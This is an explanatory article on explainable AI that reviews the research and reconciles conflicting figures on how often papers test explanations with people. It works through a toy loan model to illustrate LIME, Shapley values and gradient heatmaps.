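# What systematic reviews show about explainable AI: its methods, how they are tested, and why they explain models more often than deployed systems

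## What is being explained: models, systems and the research on both

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray, into a prediction. Its settings come from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Many models are so large that even their developers cannot tell by inspecting them why an input led to a particular output. Researchers call these models black boxes.

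In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition of an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. "Reasoning" here means how the model got from a particular input to a particular output, "functioning" means its internal workings, and "behaviour" means the pattern of its inputs and outputs seen from outside. "Interpretability" turns up about as often as "explainability", and Nauta and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. Some researchers separate them but disagree on where the difference lies.

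The term "explainable AI" is older than the current wave of research. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to lead an infantry company in urban combat. The player gave orders to platoons, and the game's AI broke each order down into tasks for squads, small teams and single soldiers. A soldier's movements could therefore look unrelated to the player's orders, so the developers let the player replay the mission afterwards, click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing. They took the idea partly from Mycin, a 1970s medical program that diagnosed illness from a large set of rules. Mycin's developers had added explanations because doctors would not accept its diagnoses without reasons.

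Mycin could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had applied, since people had written those rules. A deep neural network cannot do this, because its millions of numerical parameters are set during training and none of them corresponds to a rule that anyone wrote. As these networks spread in the 2010s, interest in explaining them grew quickly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years. The wish for models that people can read is much older. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces it to regression modelling, which is over 200 years old, and to the rule-based machine learning of the 1960s.

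Not every model needs explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of software that sorts mail by postal code, which has been used long enough to show that it works well enough. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, a lender may want its loan decisions to be fair but be unable to express fairness as a complete formula that a computer could check. An explanation then gives people a chance to notice what the formula left out.

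### A loan decision

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three facts: whether they have a steady job (J), low debt (D) and a long credit history (H). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank's model is

f = 0.20 + 0.30J + 0.20D + 0.10H + 0.10·J·D

The last term adds 0.10 only for applicants who have both a steady job and low debt. The bank approves a loan at a score of 0.85 or above. With three yes-or-no facts there are only eight possible applicants:

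| Steady job (J) | Low debt (D) | Long history (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | Approve |

One applicant appears in the bank's records with J = 1, D = 1 and H = 0. The score is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know why.

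Real credit models use many more inputs than this, but anyone can check an explanation of a toy model by hand.

In the notation of Nauta and colleagues, *f* is the model, *x* is the input (here J = 1, D = 1, H = 0), *f(x)* is the prediction (here 0.80), and *e* is the method that produces an explanation. A local explanation, *e(f(x))*, accounts for a single prediction, here the applicant's 0.80. A global explanation, *e(f)*, accounts for the model as a whole. For the bank's model, it would include the fact that a steady job adds 0.30 to anyone's score, or 0.40 if the person also has low debt, and that a long credit history always adds 0.10. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a local explanation suits someone who needs a justification for one decision, while a global one is more useful to someone looking for bias across many decisions.

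The bank's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough to serve as its own explanation (*e = f*). If the bank replaced the formula with a neural network trained on its past loans, nobody could read the reasons for a decision directly from the network. The bank would need a post-hoc method, which explains a model after it has been trained, often by building a simpler account of what the model does.

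Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Rudin and colleagues, in a survey also called *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), complain that review papers have "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. They add that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of calling a model "inherently interpretable", a claim they say needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives more weight to some words than to others. Some researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation of the model's output, but later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

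### The model and the deployed system

The model *f* only returned the number 0.80. The refusal also depended on the cut-off of 0.85, which somebody at the bank chose. Other software fetched the applicant's records and converted them into ones and zeros, and a screen or a letter delivered the result. A loan officer may be able to overrule the score, and a team may watch for errors. The deployed system is the model together with all of this, including the people who act on its output.

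The definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" are not settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from academic papers, regulations and technical standards, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A recital in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, similarly states that a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

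Responsibility for harm can depend on the distinction between a model and a system. Sun and colleagues describe a case in China in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had built around the model had drawn out the obscene replies.

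It also changes what an explanation has to cover. An explanation of *f* takes the values of J, D and H as given. An explanation of the deployed system has to cover where the bank got those values, why it set the cut-off at 0.85 and whether anyone can reverse the refusal. The applicant may care about these questions more than about the formula.

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, illustrate this with a car's navigation system. The route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next opportunity, and the driver can't see why. The cause is a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find that message in the system's log, but most drivers would find the log useless and would do better with a symbol on the map. Bohlender and Köhl conclude that a system is explainable only in a particular respect and to a particular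 group of people. A bank that advertises an explainable lending system has therefore not said which part of the system it can explain or to whom.

### Judging an explanation

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Other researchers call faithfulness "correctness" or "fidelity" and plausibility "coherence".

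If the bank told the applicant that the requested loan was too large, the explanation would be plausible, since banks do refuse large loans, but unfaithful, because the size of the loan does not appear in *f*. A faithful explanation can also look absurd if the model was trained on flawed data and came to rely on something absurd. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model has failed. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge faithfulness at all by looking at explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation.

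How, then, should researchers test explanations? Most of the literature uses a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim, which has three levels.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. For example, loan officers would work through real applications using the explanations, and researchers would measure whether the officers caught more of the model's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also compare the result with how well the officers do when another person explains the cases. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the explanations help experts do the task.

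Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of experts and a simplified task instead of the real one. Participants might see an applicant's details and an explanation, then try to predict the model's score or say what would have to change for the score to reach a certain level. This is cheaper and suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow when they have little time.

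In functionally grounded evaluation, or automated evaluation, a computer calculates a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how short it is, without involving any participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy is a good one. They also allow it for methods that are still immature and for cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

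The three levels roughly rank how well a study tests an explanation's usefulness, with the expert study as the best test, but the ranking does not hold for faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an invented case in which a program highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The program highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

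### Kinds of review

The field has so many papers that anyone who wants an overall picture depends on reviews. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. In practice, reviewers publish their search terms, select papers by stated rules and record the same details about each. For example, Sun and colleagues, in their study of definitions, searched three databases for papers in which a word like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They found 896 records and kept 37.

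A scoping review also follows a structured process, but it aims to map a field. *Systematic review or scoping review?* (Munn, Peters and colleagues, 2018) recommends a scoping review for finding out what kinds of evidence exist, how authors use a concept or how researchers conduct studies, and a systematic review for questions such as whether a treatment works. In a scoping review, reviewers generally do not assess the quality of the included studies, so the results are a weaker basis for practical decisions.

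*What guidance is available for researchers conducting overviews of reviews* (Pollock, Fernandes and colleagues, 2016) describes an overview, or review of reviews, as compiling data from several systematic reviews into a single synthesis. XAI has looser versions of this. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises one by Schwalbe and Finzel, who combined the classification schemes of earlier surveys into a single scheme that they meant to be complete.

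Many systematic reviewers follow PRISMA, a reporting guideline with a 27-item checklist. Authors who follow it give the full search strategy for every database and the date of the last search. They state their rules for including papers, how many people screened each record and whether they did so independently. They also report how many records remained at each stage, ideally in a flow diagram, and name the papers that seemed to qualify but didn't, explaining why they excluded each one.

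All this lets a reader retrace the work, but it does not show that the work was good. Page and colleagues warn against using PRISMA to assess a review's quality. They designed it mainly for studies of health treatments, although many items apply elsewhere. *Scoping reviews* (Peters, Marnie and colleagues, 2021) notes that many reviews call themselves systematic when they are not, or report following PRISMA when they did not.

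In XAI, the line between systematic and scoping reviews is blurred even in careful work. Nauta and colleagues call their study a systematic review, and it has the published search and fixed coding scheme that the name implies. But much of it covers how researchers evaluate their explanation methods, and Munn and colleagues give studying how research is done as one reason to conduct a scoping review. The percentages in such a review show how common a practice is among researchers, not whether it works.

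## How the reviews find and count papers, and why their figures disagree

Three reviews have measured how often XAI researchers test their explanations on people, and the highest figure is about thirty times the lowest. Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of papers proposing an explanation method included a user study, in which researchers give people explanations and measure their understanding, trust or decisions. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which urges the field to settle its definitions before producing more methods, puts the share at 11%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.7%.

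Much of the disagreement comes from where the reviewers searched, which words they searched for and which total they divided by.

### From search terms to a percentage

Suppose a research team develops a method for explaining the bank's loan model, tests it with loan officers, and titles the paper "Explaining Refused Loans". The abstract describes "an explainable AI method" and reports that "in a user study, thirty loan officers caught more of the model's mistakes". Whether a review counts this paper depends on the review's search terms, databases, screening rules and coding, the step where reviewers record the same kinds of facts about every paper.

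Nauta and colleagues searched only titles, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Their search would have found the loan paper, but not if the team had called it "Transparent Credit Scoring". They knew they would miss such papers, but searching abstracts for general words like "explain" returned many more irrelevant results and they had limited time, so they chose high precision over high recall. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. A reader can often estimate precision from the numbers in a review, but recall is much harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the papers the search missed.

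Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian for three months on their search terms. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" within one word of "AI" or "machine learning". This search would have found the loan paper through the phrase "explainable AI", but would have missed an abstract whose only relevant phrase was "an interpretable neural network". Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable".

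The choice of database can matter as much as the search terms. Nauta and colleagues used DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and included only papers from twelve leading conferences from 2014 to 2020. They would have missed the loan paper if it had come out in a finance journal. Moshkovitz and colleagues took their main sample from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, which covers many fields of science, and included preprints (papers that authors post online before or without formal publication).

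Databases can return very different numbers of papers for the same query. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) searched five databases for existing reviews of XAI, using one query adapted to each search engine. Scopus returned 92 articles, ScienceDirect 80, Springer 41, IEEE 12 and ACM 4.

Reviewers then screen the papers they have found. Nauta and colleagues found 606 papers by searching titles. They removed 112 workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces, which left 494. They then dropped 133 that did not introduce, apply or evaluate a way of explaining a machine-learning model, including papers that used "explain" or "interpret" in some other sense. That left 361. To study how researchers test new methods, they also set aside 49 papers that only applied or evaluated existing ones, which left 312.

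That last step could have changed the result noticeably. About 69 of the 312 papers (22%) contained a user study. If Nauta and colleagues had kept the other 49 papers, the share would have been 19% if none of those contained a user study and 33% if all of them did.

Reviews differ in how they handle borderline cases. Nauta and colleagues read each paper's main text but not its appendices, so they would have missed a user study that appeared only in an appendix. Suh and colleagues gave a paper a 1 if its authors had tested their method in any experiment with people and a 0 otherwise, including when they had only compared their explanations with labels people had supplied earlier. Some papers that got a 1 had tested their method on just two or three experts. By contrast, Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, left out every study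 with five participants or fewer.

Even with clear rules, two people can code the same paper differently. Nauta and colleagues had two reviewers decide independently whether to include each of 81 papers, and the two agreed on 68, or 84%. Since some of that agreement would happen by luck, they also reported Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Nauta and colleagues got 0.625, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 57% of the papers. The first reviewer had found most of the 81 papers difficult, so agreement on ordinary papers was probably higher. The figure covers only the decision to include a paper, not the later decision about whether it contained a user study. For the user-study decision, Nauta checked the coding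 of every included paper a second time.

### Where the 0.7% comes from

The three shares look less contradictory next to the counts behind them.

| Review | Papers in the denominator | Papers with a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that propose an explanation method, from twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | about 69 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, from three conferences, 2023–2024 | about 65 | 11% |
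| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints with XAI terms in the title or abstract | 128 | 0.7% |

Suh and colleagues found more user studies than either of the other teams. Their share is so low because they divided by a total nearly 60 times as large as the one Nauta and colleagues used.

The problem with the 0.7% figure is that nobody read most of the 18,254 papers in its denominator. Suh and colleagues started with those papers and ran a second search that added terms for testing with people, which matched only 253. Three people scored each of the 253 and agreed that 16 were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) had tested their method with people and 109 had not. The 0.7% figure divides the same 128 by all 18,254 papers, which assumes that none of the 18,001 papers outside the second search included a human evaluation.

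MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, obscured this when it announced that the team had reviewed more than 18,000 papers, although the team scored only 253 by hand.

The second search determines whether the assumption is reasonable. It required "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluat-", "validat-", "feedback" or "interview". Suh and colleagues joined the two groups with the operator PRE/1. According to a University of Oulu library guide, PRE requires the words to appear in the given order. The 1 means that at most one other word may come between them.

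The list does not include the word "study". *What makes a Scopus search complex*, a help page for users of the database, notes that Scopus matches such terms loosely, so that plurals and spelling variants also count. But "study" is not a variant of any word on the list, so the phrase "user study", the standard name for this kind of research, does not match by itself. Here is how the rule would treat some phrases that might appear in an abstract:

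| Phrase in the abstract | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "a user evaluation" | Yes | Both words are on the lists |
| "a user study evaluating our method" | Yes | Only one word separates "user" and "evaluating" |
| "a user study" | No | "Study" is not on the list |
| "an experiment with 30 participants" | No | "Participants" is not on the list |
| "interviews with users" | No | The words are in the wrong order |
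| "a model trained on human feedback" | Yes | The words match, although nobody tested an explanation |

The paper on refused loans would be one of the 18,254, because its abstract mentions explainable AI. But it calls its test a "user study", so nobody on the team would have read it, and they would have calculated the 0.7% as if it had no human evaluation.

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. In some of the 109 papers that scored 0, researchers used data from people to train a model or an explanation method but didn't ask anyone to evaluate the result. Suh and colleagues describe all the papers in this group as making "claims about humans", but a paper could match the search without any promise of a test on people.

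Other reviewers searched more broadly and found more user studies. Peters and Carman accepted any paper that combined a term for explainable AI with a word such as "user", "end user", "consumer" or "developer". After removing duplicates, they had 1,988 papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, followed up references and ended with 220 papers reporting user studies. Their search ended in July 2022, but they found many more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in a later search. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which used the search terms "user study", "participant" and "user evaluation", covers 97 papers. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues analysed 607 papers for *Position* (2025), a separate paper in which they call for better user studies.

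Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection that their search might be too narrow, and replied that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of XAI papers would include a test with people. The larger counts support this reply. If all 607 papers from Pičulin and colleagues were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, almost five times the published figure but still very low. However, some of the 607 may lie outside that set, and Pičulin and colleagues may have missed some user studies.

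The factor of ten is still a guess. The team could have estimated it by reading a random sample of the papers that the second search rejected. If they had read 300 and found user studies in 15, the rate would have been 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 8%), which would suggest that the search had missed about 900 papers.

The denominator also includes papers that don't need a user study. Suh and colleagues mention scientists who use explanations to discover how a natural system works. Experts can check such a discovery without testing whether people understand the explanation. Suh and colleagues believe these papers are a small minority. Their search would also have picked up any paper that applied an existing explanation tool and mentioned XAI in the abstract, such as a report on a new credit model. Nauta and colleagues left such papers out of their 312.

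In one correction, Suh and colleagues assumed that off-topic papers were as common among all 18,254 papers as among the 253 they had scored, and removed the same fraction. The result was still about 0.7%. But they did not check this assumption, and papers that mention testing with people may differ from the rest.

They also write that among every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight validate their explanations with people. Their data cannot support this because they did not examine those papers. All 128 papers with a human evaluation came from the group that did mention humans.

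The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because it counts only the 128 papers that the team confirmed had some form of human evaluation.

### Why 22% and 11% differ

The reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues are easier to compare, because both teams coded every paper included in their percentages. The choice of conferences does not explain why they report different shares of papers with a user study. Nauta and colleagues, whose review is the earlier one, found 26% at NeurIPS, 24% at ICLR and 19% at ICML. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at the same three conferences and found between 9% and 11% each year.

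Researchers at these conferences may now test their explanations on people about half as often, but the two reviews counted different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues calculated their share only for papers that introduced a method, while about a quarter of the papers in the later review did not propose one as their main contribution. The later review also included many papers on the internal workings of neural networks, and such work is often done to understand the network rather than to help a user.

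Figures from two other conferences also suggest that the decline was not uniform. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 13% of papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 19% of the 2025 papers. At ACL, which covers language processing, the share fell from 33% to 20%. These figures come from small numbers of papers, so the changes may be partly due to chance.

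Another difference is that Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to code the papers instead of doing it themselves. After the keyword search, they used it to select the papers that were mainly about explainability, and then to answer 20 true-or-false questions about each of the 617 that remained. One question was whether the paper claimed to evaluate the benefits of interpretability or explainability in a user study with real humans. The team stresses that it used the model only to record what papers claim, not to judge whether the science was good.

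The model answered 20 questions about each of 617 papers, giving 12,340 answers. To check them, the team picked 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. The model's answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25, or 88%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 96%, so the model may be nearly as reliable as a careful person or may get more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

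The check is even weaker evidence about user studies. With 25 pairs spread over 20 questions, each question came up about once on average, and there is a better than one-in-four chance that the user-study question did not come up at all. Percentage agreement can also overstate a coder's accuracy when what it is looking for is rare. If 11% of papers contain a user study, a program that always answered "false" would be right 89% of the time and would find none of them. Kappa corrects for this, but the team reported only percentage agreement.

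Still, the model's errors probably don't explain the whole gap. If the model had found only 88% of the real user studies and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 12% instead of 11%. For the true share to be 22%, the model would have had to miss more than half of them. That is possible, but the question was fairly simple. It seems more likely that the two sets of papers differ, although neither review shows why.

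Researchers could have the same model answer the same questions about the 312 earlier papers, then compare its answers with the labels that Nauta and colleagues published alongside the list of papers. This would show how often the model misses a user study that human readers found.

Current evidence suggests that between a tenth and a quarter of XAI papers at the leading machine-learning conferences include a user study. The share is probably lower across the wider literature, perhaps a few per cent, but nobody has measured it well. There is good evidence that XAI researchers rarely test their explanations on people, but not that 99% of explanation methods have never had such a test.

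### Reviews of reviews

*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* combines 40 systematic reviews; a tertiary review is a review of reviews. The researchers found 229 articles in five databases and added one by hand. Removing duplicates left 197. They kept 51 based on titles and abstracts, then dropped 11 that did not discuss explanation methods in enough depth. They also found 27 more reviews by checking reference lists, but did not have time to read those in full and listed them in an appendix.

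The main result is a set of grids. Each row is one of twelve kinds of explanation, such as a heatmap or a decision tree, and each column is a feature such as the type of data or the type of model. If the reviewers found research on a combination, they put a reference in the cell. Otherwise they marked the cell as open for research or as currently unfeasible. They found 14 open combinations.

An open cell does not prove that nobody has done the research. For example, the reviewers marked heatmaps for tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) as open, then came across a paper on exactly that while their article was in peer review. This kind of overview can include a paper only after another review has covered it, so it easily misses recent work. The included reviews had mostly appeared by December 2022, and the tertiary review came out in August 2024.

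The grids record only whether research exists, so a cell looks the same whether it stands for one paper or five hundred. This design avoids double counting, a serious risk when someone adds up figures from several reviews. If two reviews each cover 100 papers and each find 20 with a user study, adding them gives 40 out of 200, or 20%. But if 40 of the papers appear in both reviews, including 15 with a user study, there are only 160 papers, and 25 of them, or about 16%, have a user study.

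The same caution applies to the collections of user studies above. Their 97, 220, 607 and 128 papers add up to 1,052, but the four searches covered overlapping years and topics, so many papers probably appear in more than one collection. Overlap can also make a finding look better supported than it is. If ten reviews report that a method is popular, they may be counting many of the same papers. Even the tertiary review is not fully independent of its sources, since it filled some of its last empty cells from the online database that Nauta and colleagues had built.

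### Questions to ask about a review

A reader who meets a percentage from a review of XAI can learn a lot from a few questions:

- What is the denominator? "XAI papers" may mean papers that propose a new method, or any paper with "XAI" in its abstract.
- How many of those papers did someone actually read, and did the reviewers check a sample of the ones they rejected?
- Would the search have found a relevant paper that the reader already knows?
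- Which databases, conferences and years did the reviewers cover, and when did they run the search?
- What did a paper need to contain to count as a "yes", and did the reviewers look in the appendices?
- Who or what did the coding, and how often did a second coder agree on the particular question behind the percentage?
- If several reviews support the same claim, how many papers do they share?

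## How the main kinds of explanation method work

Most reviews sort explanation methods by what they produce, such as a score for each input, a rule or an example from the training data. Which of these is useful depends on why someone wants the explanation. A person refused a loan may want to know what to change, while a developer looking for a fault may want to know which past loans caused the model's error. Methods also differ in the access they need. Some only send inputs to the model and record its outputs, so a researcher can use them on another company's model. Others require the training data or the numbers inside the network.

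| Kind of method | Question it can answer | What it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each fact contribute to this score? | Inputs and outputs |
| Image heatmap | Which parts of the picture affected this prediction? | The inside of the network |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for a different decision? | Inputs and outputs |
| Rules and surrogate trees | What simple rule gives the same decisions? | Inputs and outputs |
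| Examples | Which past cases resemble this one or shaped the prediction? | The training data |
| Interpretable model | How does the model reach any of its predictions? | A model simple enough to read |
| Concepts and circuits | What does the network compute on the way to its output? | The inside of the network |
| Explanation in words | What reasons does the model give? | A model that writes text |

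### Feature attribution with LIME

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods. LIME builds a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original near a single input.

To explain the applicant's 0.80, LIME would make copies of the application with some features switched off, get the bank's score for each copy, and give more weight to copies closer to the original. With many features it would draw the copies at random. Here there are only four possible versions, because LIME switches off only features that are present and H is already 0. Suppose that each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight:

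| Steady job (J) | Low debt (D) | Bank's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

LIME then looks for the formula g = a + bJ + cD that makes the weighted error as small as possible:

error = sum over the copies of weight × (f − g)²

The best fit is g = 0.156 + 0.367J + 0.267D. The explanation is the two coefficients, 0.367 for the steady job and 0.267 for low debt. Neither number appears in the bank's formula, because the surrogate has no J·D term and the fit spreads that term's coefficient of 0.10 over the other terms.

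The result also depends on the weights. If all four copies counted equally, the coefficients would be 0.35 and 0.25. If nearly all the weight were on the original application, they would approach 0.40 and 0.30. The bank's formula provides no basis for choosing between these weightings.

LIME removes words from a text or greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94% of posts it was not trained on. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the program had learned a quirk of the collection that would not hold elsewhere.

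LIME has several weaknesses. It usually draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a straight-line surrogate may fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the input. Some patterns also can't be explained by the pieces that LIME switches on and off. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no single patch of the photo is responsible for the label.

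LIME's coefficients can also be hard to interpret. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME approximates probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, with a formula that can produce any number. Fitting the formula to the model's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, would avoid this mismatch, but the coefficients would then no longer describe changes in probability.

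### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. Feature *i* receives

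φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a group of features and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* count as present. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the group's score. The first bracket is the chance that the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i* when features are added in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds to the score over all possible orders.

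For the loan, take as the baseline someone with no steady job, no low debt and no long credit history, whose score is 0.20. The gap to explain is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Start from the baseline and switch to the applicant's real values one at a time, in each of the six possible orders:

| Order | J adds | D adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, D, H | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| J, H, D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| H, J, D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
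| D, J, H | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D, H, J | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| H, D, J | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.25** | **0** |

The three averages add up to 0.60, as they must. In the table, the J·D term adds 0.10 only when both facts are in place, so whichever of the two is added later gets the whole 0.10. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.05 on average. The total is 0.30 + 0.05 for the steady job and 0.20 + 0.05 for low debt.

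A long credit history is the only one of the three facts that the applicant lacks, but it gets 0 because the baseline lacks it too. If the bank instead used an approved applicant with all three facts and a score of 0.90 as the baseline, J and D would get 0 because they match the baseline, and H would get −0.10. Both explanations are correct. The first explains why the score is 0.80 rather than 0.20, and the second explains why it is 0.80 rather than 0.90. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline and that researchers should report these choices along with the scores.

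The main argument for Shapley values is a proof by Lundberg and Lee. They listed three properties that an attribution should have and proved that, once *v* is fixed, only Shapley values have all three. First, the baseline and the scores should add up exactly to the prediction (local accuracy). Second, a missing feature should get 0. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score should not fall (consistency). The LIME surrogate above fails on local accuracy because it gives the applicant 0.79 instead of 0.80. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes LIME's regression return exact Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

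The proof does not specify what *v(S)* should be, and most models cannot run with a feature missing. One option is to replace the missing values with baseline values or with values from other people's records. If people with steady jobs nearly always have low debt, this creates applicants who hardly exist, and the explanation then depends on how the model scores them. The other option is to average only over records that match the features in *S*. But if a steady job and low debt always went together in the bank's records, knowing one would reveal the other, so they would get equal credit even though the formula gives the job more weight. Sarpong and Commey describe researchers on both sides of this dispute, and favour the first option for finding faults in a model and the second for studying how features predict the outcome in real data.

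Exact calculation also takes much more computation as features are added. Three features have 8 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of combinations. A variant, TreeSHAP, calculates exact values quickly, but only for models built from decision trees.

### Heatmaps for images

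Heatmaps are attributions for pictures, with colours showing the score of each pixel or region. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The software that trains a network already calculates gradients, so producing the heatmap takes only one backward pass through the network.

The bank's formula shows how a gradient differs from a Shapley value. If J, D and H can take any value from 0 to 1, the applicant's gradient is 0.40 for J, 0.30 for D and 0.10 for H. The credit history now gets a positive score because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, not what the feature has contributed so far.

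This causes trouble when a score has levelled off. A network that is already certain that a photo shows a dog may hardly react to a small change in the dog's ears, even if it recognised the dog by them. The gradient there is close to 0. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by starting from a baseline, often a black image, moving gradually to the real one and averaging the gradients along the way:

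attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient for feature i on the path

On the path from the all-zero applicant to the real one, the gradient for J rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.40, averaging 0.35. Low debt gets 0.25, so the method agrees with Shapley in this case. With a black image as the baseline, though, the first bracket is 0 for every black pixel, so those pixels all score 0, which is a poor result for a model that looks for dark spots on an X-ray.

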